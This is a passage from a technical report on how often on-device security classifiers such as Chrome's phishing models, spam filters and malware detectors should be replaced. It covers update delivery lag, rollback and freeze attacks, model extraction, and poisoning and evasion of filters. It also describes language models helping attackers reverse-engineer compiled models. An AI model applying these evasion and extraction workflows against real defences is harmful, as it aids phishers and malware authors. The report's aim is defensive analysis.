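Google can replace Chrome's phishing models without releasing a new version of the browser, but it seems to have done so rarely. Pourmohamad and colleagues retested the text-and-structure model whenever they saw it change, and examined six versions between September 2019 and April 2023. If they caught every change, Google updated the model about once every eight or nine months.

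Since May 2025, Chrome on desktop has had another check, which uses Google's on-device language model Gemini Nano. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the check arrived in Chrome 137 and that Google was already using it against tech-support scams. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the check starts when a page does something typical of these scams, such as locking the keyboard. Gemini Nano extracts signals from the page, including its apparent purpose, and Safe Browsing, Google's online blocking service, then makes the final decision.

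This arrangement lets Google change the decision on its servers at any time, without sending anything to the device. Attackers can study Gemini Nano on their own computers, but they can't see how the servers use its output, and testing a page against the servers reveals the page to Google. However, Google sends these signals only for users who have turned on Chrome's Enhanced Protection. Other users benefit once Google adds a site to its blocklists. A page that avoids the initial triggers also never reaches Gemini Nano.

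Google doesn't appear to publish a schedule for replacing Gemini Nano or the phishing models.

### When the campaign ends first

Blocklists change much faster than models but still lag behind new phishing sites. In April 2023, Pourmohamad and colleagues put up harmless imitation phishing sites and, without reporting them, left Chrome to find them. Of the sites that made no attempt to hide from Google's crawlers, the blocklist included none after 30 minutes, 10% after an hour and 51% after a week. Among the sites that Google blocked, the median delay was 110 minutes. Earlier research they cite found that 75% of victims reach a phishing page before it is blocklisted.

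New model versions are even less likely to arrive in time. If a site appears at a random moment and stays up for a time L, and new versions arrive every T, the chance that one arrives while the site is up is L/T, or 100% if L is longer than T. The table uses this formula and assumes that every device gets the new version immediately.

| The site exists for | New version every hour | Every day | Every week | Every 30 days |
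|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 17% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 1 day | 100% | 100% | 14% | 3% |
| 1 week | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 30 days | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row applies to many scams, since Google puts the average life of a malicious site at less than ten minutes. With weekly releases, about one such site in 1,000 would still be online when the next version arrived. Even with hourly releases, five out of six would already be gone.

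A phishing campaign can last much longer than any of its sites, because a phisher can copy the same page to a new address. *PhishTime* (2020), a long-running measurement of phishing blocklists, found that phishers could also reuse a domain for several attacks. Sites on reused domains that tried to evade detection took up to 1 hour and 20 minutes longer to block than sites that didn't.

The value of rotation depends on how long phishers keep using the same altered page across all the sites that show it. Nobody seems to have published a recent measurement. If phishers use a page for only a few hours, a new model can help only against the next campaign, and only if that campaign reuses the same alterations. If they use it for several months, weekly releases could make the page ineffective for most of that time.

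### Late labels, poisoned feedback and false alarms

Retraining a filter to catch a new spam or phishing tactic requires correctly labeled examples. Somebody first has to notice that the filter made a mistake, and the earliest labels often come from people who have already received the message or visited the page. A spammer who sends ten million messages in an afternoon has finished before a filter that retrains overnight can respond.

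Chrome doesn't report phishing pages that its on-device model misses, so Google has to find them in other ways, such as user reports or its own crawling, before it can train on them.

Attackers can also supply misleading training examples. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, useless. The attacker sends spam full of ordinary words. Users correctly label it as spam, the filter learns that ordinary words are suspicious, and it starts to block legitimate mail. In a targeted version, the attacker fills spam with words likely to appear in one particular message, such as a competitor's bid, so that the filter blocks it.

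A good-word attack and a poisoning attack can use much the same email. The added words may get spam past a filter that doesn't retrain, but they may teach one that does to block legitimate messages. Lowd and Meek used 5,000 new messages, equal to 1% of the original training set, and gave the altered ones extra weight so the filter would respond faster. Weighting real user feedback this way would also give a poisoner more influence.

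Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two defenses that researchers proposed after seeing a poisoned filter block more legitimate mail. One ignores common words, and the other gives less weight to words an attacker could easily guess and more to words particular to the recipient. The second defense suits a filter trained for one person better than one that a vendor sends to everybody.

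False alarms limit how aggressively a vendor can retrain. Lowd and Meek let their filters block 10% of legitimate mail, though some of that mail was mislabeled. When they tried 5%, the filters became easier to fool, presumably because spam needs fewer changes to get past a more lenient threshold. A vendor can recheck false alarms before each release, but more frequent releases leave less time for this.

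### Filters on servers and filters on devices

An email provider can replace a server-side filter in minutes, and every user gets the new version at once. The provider also sees the attacker's test messages. In Lowd and Meek's 2005 study, an attacker needed thousands of test messages to find a short list of good words and more than 60,000 to find the best ones. They thought it would be reasonable to send 100,000 test emails to get 10 million messages past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

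Keeping a filter's weights on a server delays attackers but doesn't stop them. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives efficient methods for learning enough about a linear filter to evade it, using only the filter's answers. Randomizing those answers doesn't help much either, because attackers can send more queries and average the results.

An attacker doesn't need to send test messages to a filter that runs on a phone or PC. After extracting a weighted word filter, the attacker can sort its words by weight to get the list that took more than 60,000 messages to find on a server, and can do the same with each new version. The vendor can't withhold the weights the way Google does for the keyed file classifier in Gmail.

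## How long does a new model take to reach every device, and who can keep the old one?

If a new model spreads the way ordinary app updates do, it can reach nine in ten games consoles within a day, but may take more than a year to reach the same share of Android phones. It will probably never reach every device. Anyone who controls a device can usually keep the old model on it.

### Four delivery routes

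An on-device classifier can arrive in an operating-system update, an app update, a separate download, or new firmware (the built-in software of devices such as routers and cameras).

Operating-system updates are slow on Android because Google depends on phone makers to deliver them. Google released Android 17 on June 16, 2026, for its own Pixel phones. Samsung, the largest Android phone maker, didn't begin updating its Galaxy S26 phones until September 16 and reached the S23 series in October, according to International Business Times' *Android 17 Stuck on Just 1% of Phones Four Months After Launch*.

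Security fixes have a similar problem. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (2024) found that phone makers took 52 days after a chip maker published a flaw to offer an update for half of the affected models. For 43% of the flaws, no phone maker published an update. Browsers do much better because the company that writes the fix also ships it, and 96% of Chrome's flaws had a fix on the day they became public. But a company that controls the whole chain can still be slow. *Aftershock* (2026) reports a median of 181 days between a fix in Linux, on which Android is based, and its release for Google's Pixel phones, although this comes from only eight cases.

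Google can also update parts of Android directly, through Google Play system updates. Even enthusiasts overlook these, according to a poll of readers of the website Android Authority reported in *42% of Android users miss this critical update* (Gülen, 2025).

App updates give the developer more control. Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* explains how developers can ship models through its app store in "AI packs" of up to 1.5 GB each. The phone can download a pack when the user installs the app, in the background soon afterward, or when the app first needs it. Google updates the packs together with the app, so a developer has to release a new version of the app to replace a model.

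Google Play downloads only the parts of a file that have changed. This probably saves little with a retrained model, since nearly every weight is different, but the saving hardly matters for small classifiers. Downloads over 200 MB wait for Wi-Fi or the user's permission to use mobile data, and Magika's weights take up only 1 MB. Users who installed the app from somewhere other than Google Play may have to approve the download first, and approving it also updates the app.

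In *Android On-device AI Model Delivery and Version Management*, the engineering blogger xckevin objects that this system ties models to app releases and doesn't work in many other app stores. xckevin recommends serving models from the developer's own servers, as Google does with Chrome's phishing models. The app can then fetch a new model whenever it is running and online, but the developer has to build the version checks, staged releases and signatures that an app store would otherwise provide.

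Firmware is usually the slowest route. *Dynamic Vulnerability Patching for Heterogeneous Embedded Systems Using Stack Frame Reconstruction* (2025) reports that an upgrade takes three to six months for FreeRTOS and Zephyr, two operating systems for small devices, and that TizenRT may take more than a year to patch a known flaw. These systems mostly replace the entire firmware image, often interrupting the device's work. *HADES-IoT* (2019) reports an average of more than five months between firmware releases for 15 devices from D-Link, TP-Link and ASUS.

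New firmware can also contain old parts. *One Bad Apple Spoils the Barrel* (2022) compared the third-party software components in firmware with the newest versions available when the manufacturer released it, and found that they were more than five years behind on average. A classifier bought from a supplier would be such a component, so the supplier could release a model every week while its customers kept shipping one from years ago. Some devices are hard to reach. *Automated Dynamic Firmware Analysis at Scale* (2015) mentions equipment buried in roads, where an update that requires physical access may be impossible.

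### How fast updates spread

The newest public figures for phones cover operating systems. 9to5Mac's *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (2026) and MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026) report Apple's own numbers. Heise's *New numbers on version distribution* and International Business Times report Android version shares from data that Google includes in its software for app developers.

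| System version | Measured on | Time since release | Share of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 26 | February 12, 2026 | 5 months | 66% |
| iOS 26 | June 7, 2026 | 9 months | 79% |
| Android 16 | December 2025 | 6 months | 7.5% |
| Android 16 | October 19, 2026 | 16 months | 25.4% |
| Android 17 | October 19, 2026 | 4 months | 1% |

Android 17's share should rise quickly, since Samsung's rollout had only recently begun. But 43.6% of active Android devices still ran Android 13 or older, according to KultureGeek's *Android 17 est installé sur seulement 1 % des appareils*, so a classifier that required Android 14 would not reach them. The count omits phones without Google's services, including many sold in China.

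Adoption is faster on Apple devices, but Apple also chooses when to push an update. According to MacRumors, Apple released iOS 27 on September 14, 2026, and listed it as a secondary option for people on iOS 26 until October 8. *Analýza rozšíření iOS 27* (Vaculík, 2026) reports that most iPhones were still on an earlier generation on November 1. In late October, Apple released security updates for iOS 18, 26 and 27 at the same time, so a model that ships in security updates could reach people who haven't moved to the newest system.

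App updates spread faster than new operating systems. In *Who's left behind?*, Rula, Richter and colleagues (2020) tracked about 35,000 applications from 2016 to 2020. They used the version numbers that apps and browsers send with requests to a large content delivery network, a company that serves files for other companies' websites and apps. Because they counted requests, each version's share is only a rough estimate of its share of devices.

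An update to the median app took 4 days to reach 75% of its users on iOS and 38 days on Android. Updates spread fastest on the PlayStation 4, where 65% of applications reached 90% of users within a day. The console can download updates while nobody is using it, and many games require the latest version for online play.

Automatic updating seems to affect how quickly a new model arrives more than anything else the user does. *Ninety percent updated in a week* (popey, 2023) describes that pace for Linux applications that update themselves. But in a survey for *Release Practices for Mobile Apps* (2019), 41% of phone users allowed automatic updates only for some apps, and 14.1% never allowed them.

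### From an assumed curve to a measured one

A simple formula for the share of devices still on an older version t days after a release is

R(t) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 2^(−t/3)

If 5% of devices never update and half of the others still on an old version update every three days, 8.7% of all devices would still run an old version after 14 days. That is 8.7 million of 100 million devices.

The table compares this with one version of Chrome on Android that Rula and colleagues followed:

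| Days after release | Still on an older version, by the formula | Still on an older version, measured |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 50% |
| 14 | 8.7% | Between 37% and 50% |
| 31 | 5.1% | About 37% |
| 81 | 5.0% | 25% |
| 423 | 5.0% | 10% |

With the measured curve, 37 to 50 million of the 100 million devices would still have an old version after two weeks, four to six times as many as the formula predicts. Fourteen months after the release, 10 million would still have one. But the formula underestimates how quickly iPhones update. It predicts that 43% of devices will be on an older version after four days, while the figure for the median iOS app was 25%.

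The Chrome curve measures adoption of the browser itself. Google sends Chrome's phishing models separately, so they may spread faster. Nobody seems to have published an adoption curve for a model delivered that way.

### Several versions at once

Several versions of an application are in use at once because vendors release new ones before everyone has installed the last. Rula and colleagues found a median of 10 days between an application's releases. When they weighted versions by popularity, only 7% ever reached 90% of an application's users.

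If a vendor releases a model every week and the formula above holds, then just before each release 76% of devices have the newest version, 15% have the one before, 3% have the one before that, and about 6% have something older. With the Chrome curve, the newest version would never reach half of the devices before the next release, because reaching half took eight days.

*Understanding Diffusion of Recurrent Innovations* (Lin, 2021) studied more than 17 million Android users over ten months. Most existing users who installed a new version of an app did so within days, but others kept an old version for a long time or never updated. For about 90% of app versions, more than 20% of the users were in this second group. A few users went back to an older version after trying a newer one.

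Lin also found that users were more likely to install a new version, and installed it sooner, when an app released versions less often. This is only a correlation, and apps with frequent releases may differ in other ways. If the effect is causal, a vendor who doubles the number of releases gets less than twice the benefit, at least when users have to accept the updates.

An outside attacker, who sends malicious content to other people's devices, can exploit this spread without fooling the newest version. An attack on a version from three months ago still works on every device that has kept it. Browsers include their version in each request, which Rula and colleagues' method relies on, so a malicious site can also estimate which visitors are out of date. In every country, at least 10% of requests came from software more than three months out of date, and the share was generally higher in less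 developed regions. A vendor that judges its protection by the newest model will therefore overstate it most in those regions.

Slow delivery also gives attackers time to work on the new version, because they can install it on release day while some victims wait weeks. If a working attack takes 14 days to build, the Chrome curve implies that 37% to 50% of devices will receive a version that attackers can already fool.

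### Staged rollout, and what happened without it

A vendor can reduce the risk of a bad update by sending it to a small share of devices first and expanding if nothing goes wrong. Google Play supports this for apps and the models inside them. If there is a problem, the vendor can stop the rollout or return devices to an earlier version (a vendor rollback).

Staging is especially useful for a classifier because a bad model may run normally while giving wrong answers. Suppose a new phishing model wrongly blocks one page in 10,000, and each device opens 100 pages a day. On 100 million devices, that is a million false alarms a day. If the vendor starts with 1% of devices, there would be only 10,000 a day, which should still be enough to reveal the problem.

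CrowdStrike's outage in July 2024 is the best-known case of a fast security update gone wrong. The company sells Falcon, a security program that runs on customers' computers, and sends detection content to those computers separately from the program. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC on Friday, July 19, as part of its regular operations, to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

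CrowdStrike's tool for checking content before release had a bug and approved a faulty file. In the company's account, printed in the magazine Intelligent Tech Channels, staff also trusted the tests they had run when they introduced this type of content, and earlier files of the same type had worked. On customers' computers, the faulty file made Falcon read memory outside its proper limits, which crashed Windows. According to The Hacker News (2024), CrowdStrike's later analysis found that the main cause was that the content type defined 21 inputs, more than Falcon supplied.

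TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that a CrowdStrike update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops. Withdrawing a file does little for a computer that crashes before it can download the correction. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online by July 24, and about 99% by July 29, compared with the week before the update.

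CrowdStrike then expanded its tests and added more deployment stages and acceptance checks for content, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). The faulty file was not a retrained model, but a file of weights is also data to the vendor and must work with the program that reads it. A model that expects one more input than the program supplies could cause a similar failure.

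*Slow adoption for new App version*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes an app released twice a week, with each version rolled out over seven days. A version at least 20 days old sometimes remained in wide use even after newer ones were available to everyone. If a weekly model were rolled out over seven days, the last devices would receive each version just as the next one began rolling out.

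A vendor rollback also brings back the old model's weaknesses. If version 8 blocks too many legitimate pages and the vendor restores version 7, every attack that worked on version 7 works again, and attackers who kept those attacks don't need to develop new ones.

### Rollback and freeze attacks

An attacker who can interfere with a device's updates may also be able to keep it on an old version. Digital signatures alone don't prevent this, because the vendor signed the old version too and that signature is still valid.

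In a rollback attack, the attacker gives the device an older signed version in place of the current one. In a freeze attack, they keep repeating an old answer to the device's question about new releases, so that it appears up to date. The Update Framework, or TUF, is an open design for software updates that addresses both. Its main protections work as follows:

1. The vendor signs a list of the current files, with a hash of each file and a version number for the list.
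2. The vendor also signs a short statement of which list is current. The statement has its own version number and expires soon, so the vendor has to keep issuing new ones.
3. The device remembers the highest version numbers it has seen and refuses anything lower.
4. The device also refuses a statement that has expired, so an attacker can repeat an old answer only until its expiry date.

The expiry date limits how far behind an attacker can keep a device before the device detects it. With weekly models, a frozen device could fall three versions behind if statements last 21 days, but at most one if they last a day. Shorter expiry periods require more frequent signing and a reliable clock on the device.

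TUF can't force an update through a connection that the attacker controls. It guarantees that a freeze can't continue "without the client being aware of the problem", but the vendor has to decide what the device does then, such as warning the user or no longer relying on the old classifier's answers.

In a fast-forward attack, an attacker raises the version numbers so far that the vendor's next genuine update looks like a rollback, and the device rejects it. TUF is designed to prevent this too. A device that rejects lower version numbers will also reject the vendor's own older release, so to roll back, the vendor has to issue the old weights under a new, higher number.

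The checks are easy to get wrong. Before version 0.3.0, the TUF library go-tuf didn't perform rollback checks correctly, and the advisory on Vulners rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity. A less obvious requirement, which VMware describes in a post about testing TUF, is that a device should still use an expired statement's version number to detect rollbacks. Otherwise, an attacker could wait for the statement to expire and then offer something older.

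Embedded devices can use the same idea. *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, requires the description accompanying each firmware update to include a sequence number that only increases. The number can be the date and time, so the manufacturer doesn't have to coordinate a separate count.

### When the owner wants the old version

All these protections assume that the device carries out the checks. This is reasonable when the user is the potential victim, since someone who wants protection from phishing has no reason to disable Chrome's updates. A device-owner attacker, who wants to defeat a classifier on their own device, can decline the update or stay offline, and may also be able to reinstall an old copy of the app. An owner who can modify the software can remove the version check. A signature prevents someone on the network from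 substituting an old model, but it doesn't give the vendor control over the owner's device.

Vendors have more leverage when the owner needs something from their servers. Online games on the PlayStation can refuse players who haven't updated. The cryptocurrency Zcash makes old releases expire when its network upgrades, according to *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* (2026). A messaging service could similarly refuse pictures from apps with an old classifier.

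Forced retirement also excludes people who can't update. If the new version needed Android 14, requiring it would cut off the 43.6% of Android devices on older systems, and their owners might have to buy another phone to upgrade. The vendor could make new models run on old systems, which requires more testing, or accept old versions for a grace period, during which attackers can use them too.

A service also has to verify which version a device is running, because an altered app can report the newest version number while using the old model or no model at all. The service would need evidence from a part of the phone that the owner can't alter, such as a secure chip. If a classifier works entirely offline, the vendor has no service to withhold from devices that keep the old model.

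## What does a new version cost the attacker, and what does it cost the defender?

Attacking a new version usually takes much less work than attacking the first, because most of the early work concerns the app around the classifier, which a routine update doesn't change. The defender needs data, training and testing for every version. A release that also changes the file format, the protection or the way the classifier reads its input makes the attacker repeat some of the early work, although language models are making parts of it much easier.

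### What the attacker pays only once

An attacker first has to find the classifier inside the app and get past any encryption. They then have to work out its preprocessing, which is the set of steps that turn a page, file or picture into the numbers the classifier reads. They also have to convert the model into a form they can compute on. After that they can build the attack. The hours in this table are invented:

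| Task | Hours for the first version | Hours if only the weights change | What makes the attacker pay again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the model | 4 | 0 | A new location in the app |
| Defeat its protection | 24 | 0 | A different protection scheme |
| Rebuild the preprocessing | 32 | 0 | Different inputs or outputs |
| Convert the model | 16 | 0 | A new file format or compiler |
| Build and test the attack | 24 | 2 | New weights |
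| Total | 100 | 2 | |

When only the weights change, the attacker can rerun the programs they wrote for the first version. They spend the two remaining hours computing and testing new adversarial examples, which is plausible for a small classifier. Miao and colleagues needed an average of 10.7 minutes on a PC to alter a phishing page so that it got past Chrome's image model.

### How often extraction succeeds

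Attackers can read many of the models in Android apps without defeating any protection. Nayan and colleagues found roughly 16,500 model files in such apps, and 48.81% were readable as they stood. That share rose between 2020 and 2023, the years they examined. It was 33.83% when they counted identical files only once, so developers seem to protect widely copied models less often than their own. The share for vendors' own malware or phishing detectors is probably closer to the lower figure.

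Encryption helps less than one might expect. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Sun, Sun and colleagues found that 60% of apps with machine-learning models protected those models, but simple analysis defeated the protection in two-thirds of the encrypted apps they examined. Most of the extracted models were commercial products, and some detected malware. The researchers contacted 12 major vendors, and five replied. Two hadn't known about the leaks or their impact, and two others knew but had no good solution.

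Nayan and colleagues had less success with protected models. They tried a published tool that copies a model from memory after the app has decrypted it, but got nothing complete and useful from any of the ten encrypted models they sampled. Some apps resisted the tool. Others required a phone number from a particular country or a local bank account before they would run the model, which would do little to stop a criminal who lives in the country and has an account. The tool also relied on recognizing known file formats, so it would have failed on an unfamiliar one.

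Nayan and colleagues point out that an attacker who recovers a model file may still have to learn from the app's code what the model does, what input it expects and what its output labels mean before attacking it. Attack tools also go out of date. The researchers gave two graduate students up to a week to get each problematic research project working, and the hardest to reproduce were more than five years old.

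### What language models change

Language models can now do part of the work of reverse engineering a compiled program, which means working out what it does without its source code. This matters to vendors who compile a classifier into machine code so that the app contains no separate model file to copy.

In *NeuroDeX*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) combined OpenAI's GPT-4o with automated analysis to turn such programs back into ordinary models. They tested 96 programs built from 12 common networks. Of these, 88 hadn't been through quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. The models recovered from those 88 were nearly identical to the originals once the researchers had fixed some errors, a few by hand. For the eight quantized programs, the recovered models gave the same top answer as the originals 72% of the time on average. A copy recovered from a quantized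 program gives an attacker a good substitute model but not the exact weights, so an attack developed on it still has to transfer to the original.

NeuroDeX's two main recovery steps took between 41 and 305 seconds per program, compared with 93 to 4,329 seconds for the best earlier tool. The earlier tool also needed separate training for each compiler version. On one small image network, the earlier tool correctly identified 43% of the operations with one compiler release and 3% with a later one, while NeuroDeX identified all of them with both. Switching to a newer compiler now hinders an attacker much less than it once did.

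Li and colleagues acknowledge that scrambling the machine code could defeat their method. Common compilers don't support this directly, and it might make the classifier slower or less accurate.

Results on ordinary programs are more mixed. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave nine language models two small programs that human analysts had already studied, one with its own network protocol and one that managed encrypted files. They scored each model's written explanation on seven points. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 were much faster than the best human analysts and came within one point of them on both programs. The other six models were less consistent.

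Two small programs are a narrow test, and phone apps can be much larger. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that 1.9% to 39.1% of them, depending on the type, were too big for even a language model that can read a million tokens (word fragments) at once.

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 puzzles that hide a secret in a program. On the hard ones, the models could map the program's structure but got stuck trying to understand what it did. Few of these attempts succeeded with a larger budget or more reasoning effort, and newer or more expensive models weren't reliably better.

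If that holds for apps with classifiers in them, spending more on a language model won't always get an attacker through the first version. But for later versions, an attacker who already understands the preprocessing needs only the routine steps, which language models already do well.

### What the defender pays every time

A vendor has to collect new examples for each release and label them correctly. The human work depends largely on how many cases are doubtful. If the old and new versions disagree on 1,000 recent files and an analyst takes three minutes to check each one, the checking takes 50 hours for one release.

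Testing for false alarms takes fewer people but a lot of data. If a classifier raises no false alarms on n harmless inputs, the vendor can be 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n, because

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n

To show that a phishing model wrongly blocks fewer than one harmless page in 10,000, the vendor needs to test it on at least 30,000 harmless pages. To show a rate below one in a million, it needs at least three million. The vendor can reuse some of these pages for the next release, but it has to keep adding new ones because legitimate websites change.

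Some classifiers take little computing to train, and others train slowly. Magika takes about a week per training run. A vendor using Ding and colleagues' pool of candidate versions would need 7 to 14 times as much computing as ordinary training takes.

Bandwidth use per device depends almost entirely on the size of the model. Sending Magika's 1 MB of weights to 100 million devices takes 100 terabytes, which costs $1,000 per release at an assumed price of one cent per gigabyte. Sending a model at Google Play's 1.5 GB limit to as many devices would cost $1.5 million. Frequent replacement is therefore much more affordable for a small classifier than for an on-device language model.

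Mistakes in a new version raise the vendor's support costs. If a bad release causes a million false alarms a day and one in 1,000 leads to a call, the vendor gets 1,000 extra calls a day until it fixes the problem.

Cars and medical devices may need further safety tests, and sometimes a regulator's approval, before a change can ship. When other companies build the classifier into their own products, as BD did with Cylance on its workstations, each may have to test the new version too.

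Protecting the model file takes little time if the vendor only encrypts it. Nayan and colleagues measured 0.05 seconds to encrypt a 1 MB model on a Pixel 6 phone and 0.02 seconds to decrypt it. Stronger protection takes much more work. ShadowNet, a research system, keeps part of the computation in a secure area of the phone's processor. A developer using it has to prepare the model, choose how to disguise it, split it in two, generate weights for the protected part and write two programs to run it. The developer would have to regenerate at least the weights for every version.

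Published defenses also address theft more often than adversarial examples. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reviewed 71 studies and found that about a third of the attack papers dealt with adversarial attacks, but none of the defense papers did. Half of the defenses were meant to protect the owner's intellectual property.

### Four rounds of retraining in NetGuise

*NetGuise* (2026) is one of the few experiments in which both sides start again after every move. Its classifier is one a censor might use to recognize an app from the first 30 packets of an encrypted connection. The evader pads and delays packets so that a blocked app looks like a particular allowed one.

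In each round, the evader trains a new traffic generator from scratch against the current classifier. The researchers then train a new classifier, also from scratch, on the original data plus an equal amount of the latest disguised traffic. The table shows how often the evader succeeded at the start and after each retraining, next to the best competing method:

| Classifier retrained | NetGuise evasion | Reduction from previous round | Best competing method |
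|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.4% | – | 61.5% |
| Once | 62.8% | 19.6 points | 32.8% |
| Twice | 52.4% | 10.4 points | 23.5% |
| Three times | 46.8% | 5.6 points | 19.4% |
| Four times | 43.5% | 3.3 points | 17.8% |

The figures of 19.6, 10.4, 5.6 and 3.3 are therefore the classifier's gains in each round, not evasion rates. The evader still succeeded more than 40% of the time in the fourth round, so reading the figures as evasion rates would wrongly suggest that retraining had nearly beaten it.

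Each gain is a little over half the one before. If that continued, evasion would level off at about 39%, though four rounds are too few to be sure. The defender has to do a full training run each round, however small the gain.

The researchers warn that catching the remaining disguised traffic would mean tightening the classifier so much that it might block legitimate apps. They didn't report a false-positive rate for the retrained classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show how lowering the evasion rate affected ordinary users.

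The setup helped both sides. The classifier got correct labels for all the disguised traffic, which a real defender would have to pay for. But it trained only on the latest round's traffic, and might have done better with the earlier rounds as well. The evader could see all 30 packets before altering the first one. When it had to commit to each packet as it came, its average success rate on the same dataset was 33.2%, even against a classifier that hadn't been retrained.

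The evader needed little compute to train its generator, a small network that took 20 passes through the data on a single consumer graphics card.

The researchers also had the classifier read 50 packets instead of 30. Evasion fell from 82.4% to 43.6%, about as much as after four rounds of retraining, and accuracy on ordinary traffic didn't suffer. But the evader still altered only the first 30 packets, so the result applies only to an evader that hasn't adapted. An evader who noticed the change could train on 50 packets, but would have to rebuild part of the system.

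A classifier that used only the direction of each packet cut evasion to 2.74%, but its score on ordinary traffic fell from 97.2% to 41.5%.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a vendor makes 12 releases. The attacker's hours come from the first table. The vendor spends 60 hours on a routine release, 50 of them checking disagreements. A new file format takes another 20 hours, and new preprocessing another 80, because the vendor must change the app and repeat more of the tests. All of these figures are assumptions.

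| What changes after the first release | Attacker's total hours | Vendor's total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 122 | 720 |
| Weights and file format | 298 | 940 |
| Weights and file format, with automatic conversion | 133 | 940 |
| Weights and preprocessing | 474 | 1,600 |

If only the weights change, 11 more releases take the attacker 22 hours. A new format each time adds 176 hours if the attacker converts each one by hand, but only 11 if a tool does it with an hour of supervision per release. The vendor's 220 extra hours would then slow the attacker very little. New preprocessing takes more work from both sides, and the attacker's share is harder to automate if language models do tend to get stuck on understanding what a program does.

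Changing the encryption key doesn't count as changing the protection. If the new key ships in the same place and the app uses it in the same way, the attacker's existing program will find it.

The vendor spends more than the attacker in every row, but that alone doesn't make rotation a bad bargain. At $50 an hour, 1,600 hours cost $80,000, which is less than a tenth of a cent per device for a vendor with 100 million devices and $8 per device for a vendor with 10,000.

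The more important comparison is between what the next version costs the attacker and what they expect to earn from it. At the same $50 an hour, new weights cost the attacker $100 per release, and new weights with new preprocessing cost $1,700. A scammer who makes $1,000 between releases would carry on if only the weights changed, but give up if the preprocessing changed too. Criminals already pay similar amounts to keep malware undetected, up to $1,000 for a crypting service according to The Record.

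Attackers can also share the work. If one of them spends 34 hours on a new version and sells the result to 100 others, the work averages about 20 minutes per buyer. New preprocessing therefore deters a scammer working alone much more than it deters scammers who buy attacks from others.

The vendor can't keep changing the preprocessing indefinitely, because there are only so many sensible ways to read a file or a web page, and every change has to keep the classifier accurate. Nasr and colleagues needed many substitute models to cover the possible byte positions when they attacked Magika. If the classifier ran on a phone, the attacker wouldn't need to guess the positions, because the app would contain the code that picks the bytes.

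### What an update reveals

An attacker who has two successive versions can run the same inputs through both and see where the answers differ. If only the new version blocks a scammer's pages, the vendor has probably seen that campaign or a similar one, and the scammer knows to change the pages. If neither version blocks them, the scammer can keep using them.

Inputs that only the old version blocked are even more useful to the attacker. At the regression rates Ghiani and colleagues measured in Android malware detectors, an attacker with 1,000 blocked samples could find as many as 30 to 60 that now get through unaltered. These would work only on devices that have updated, but the attacker can find them just by running the new classifier.

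Comparing the weights of the old and new versions helps the attacker mostly after fine-tuning. If the vendor retrained only the last layers, the attacker can see that the rest is unchanged and start from the old adversarial examples. If the vendor trained the new version from a new random start, every weight is different and the comparison shows little, even if the two versions behave almost identically.

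The comparison is easier for classifiers built from explicit rules. If an update replaced 5% of the 2,130 rules in Chrome's 2016 phishing filter, an attacker who had decoded the old list would need to decode only about 107 new rules.

Comparing the versions also shows the attacker which parts of the work on the first one still apply. If only the weights file has changed, the old programs should run as before. If some of the code has changed, the attacker knows which parts to examine. A partial download from Google Play can itself show what changed.

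This also gets around a weakness that Doria and colleagues found in language models, which may be unable to read a large program whole. They concluded that the models would need a lasting record of earlier analysis to handle larger programs. An attacker's notes on the last version provide such a record, so the model has to read only the code that changed.

A vendor can make comparing two versions less informative by rebuilding more of the app each time, so that real changes are hard to tell from incidental ones. But this makes every release harder to test, and anyone with both versions can still observe changes in the classifier's answers.

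The vendor can run the same comparison before release, then add signatures or retrain to catch any malware samples in its collection that the new version misses. It can't do this for samples that only the attacker has.

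## How often should a deployed classifier be replaced?

Replacing a classifier more often helps until the interval between releases falls to about the time attackers need to work out an attack on a new version minus the time that version takes to reach devices. If attackers need five days and delivery takes one, the limit is about four days. If delivery takes longer than attackers need, no schedule helps. Each release takes resources, so an interval longer than the limit is usually justified.

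### A formula for exposure

The formula in this section is simple arithmetic for comparing schedules, not a published result. Suppose that a vendor releases a version every T days, a device receives each version d days after its release, and attackers have a working attack a days after its release. The device then runs each version from day d until day T + d, when the next one arrives. Attackers can use an attack built for that version from day a onward, so the share of time during which the device faces such an attack is

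E₀ = (T + d − a) ÷ T

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1. For the rest of the time, attackers can still send examples made for older versions, and a share r of those work (the transfer rate). Total exposure is

E = E₀ + (1 − E₀)·r

E is the chance that an attack works at a random moment, assuming it always works against the version it was built for. The table uses a = 5 days and r = 0.35, the transfer rate between retrained copies of Google's file classifier in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*.

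| Days between releases (T) | Delivery lag in days (d) | Time facing an attack on the current version (E₀) | Total exposure (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, attackers finish two days before the device receives each version, so the device never runs a version they can't already attack. Releasing weekly or daily wouldn't change this, because delivery would still take longer than the attack.

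In the third row, the device always switches to a new version before the attack on its current one is ready, but about a third of the older attacks still work. Faster rotation cannot reduce exposure below r.

As long as T is at least a − d and delivery is faster than the attacker, the two formulas combine into

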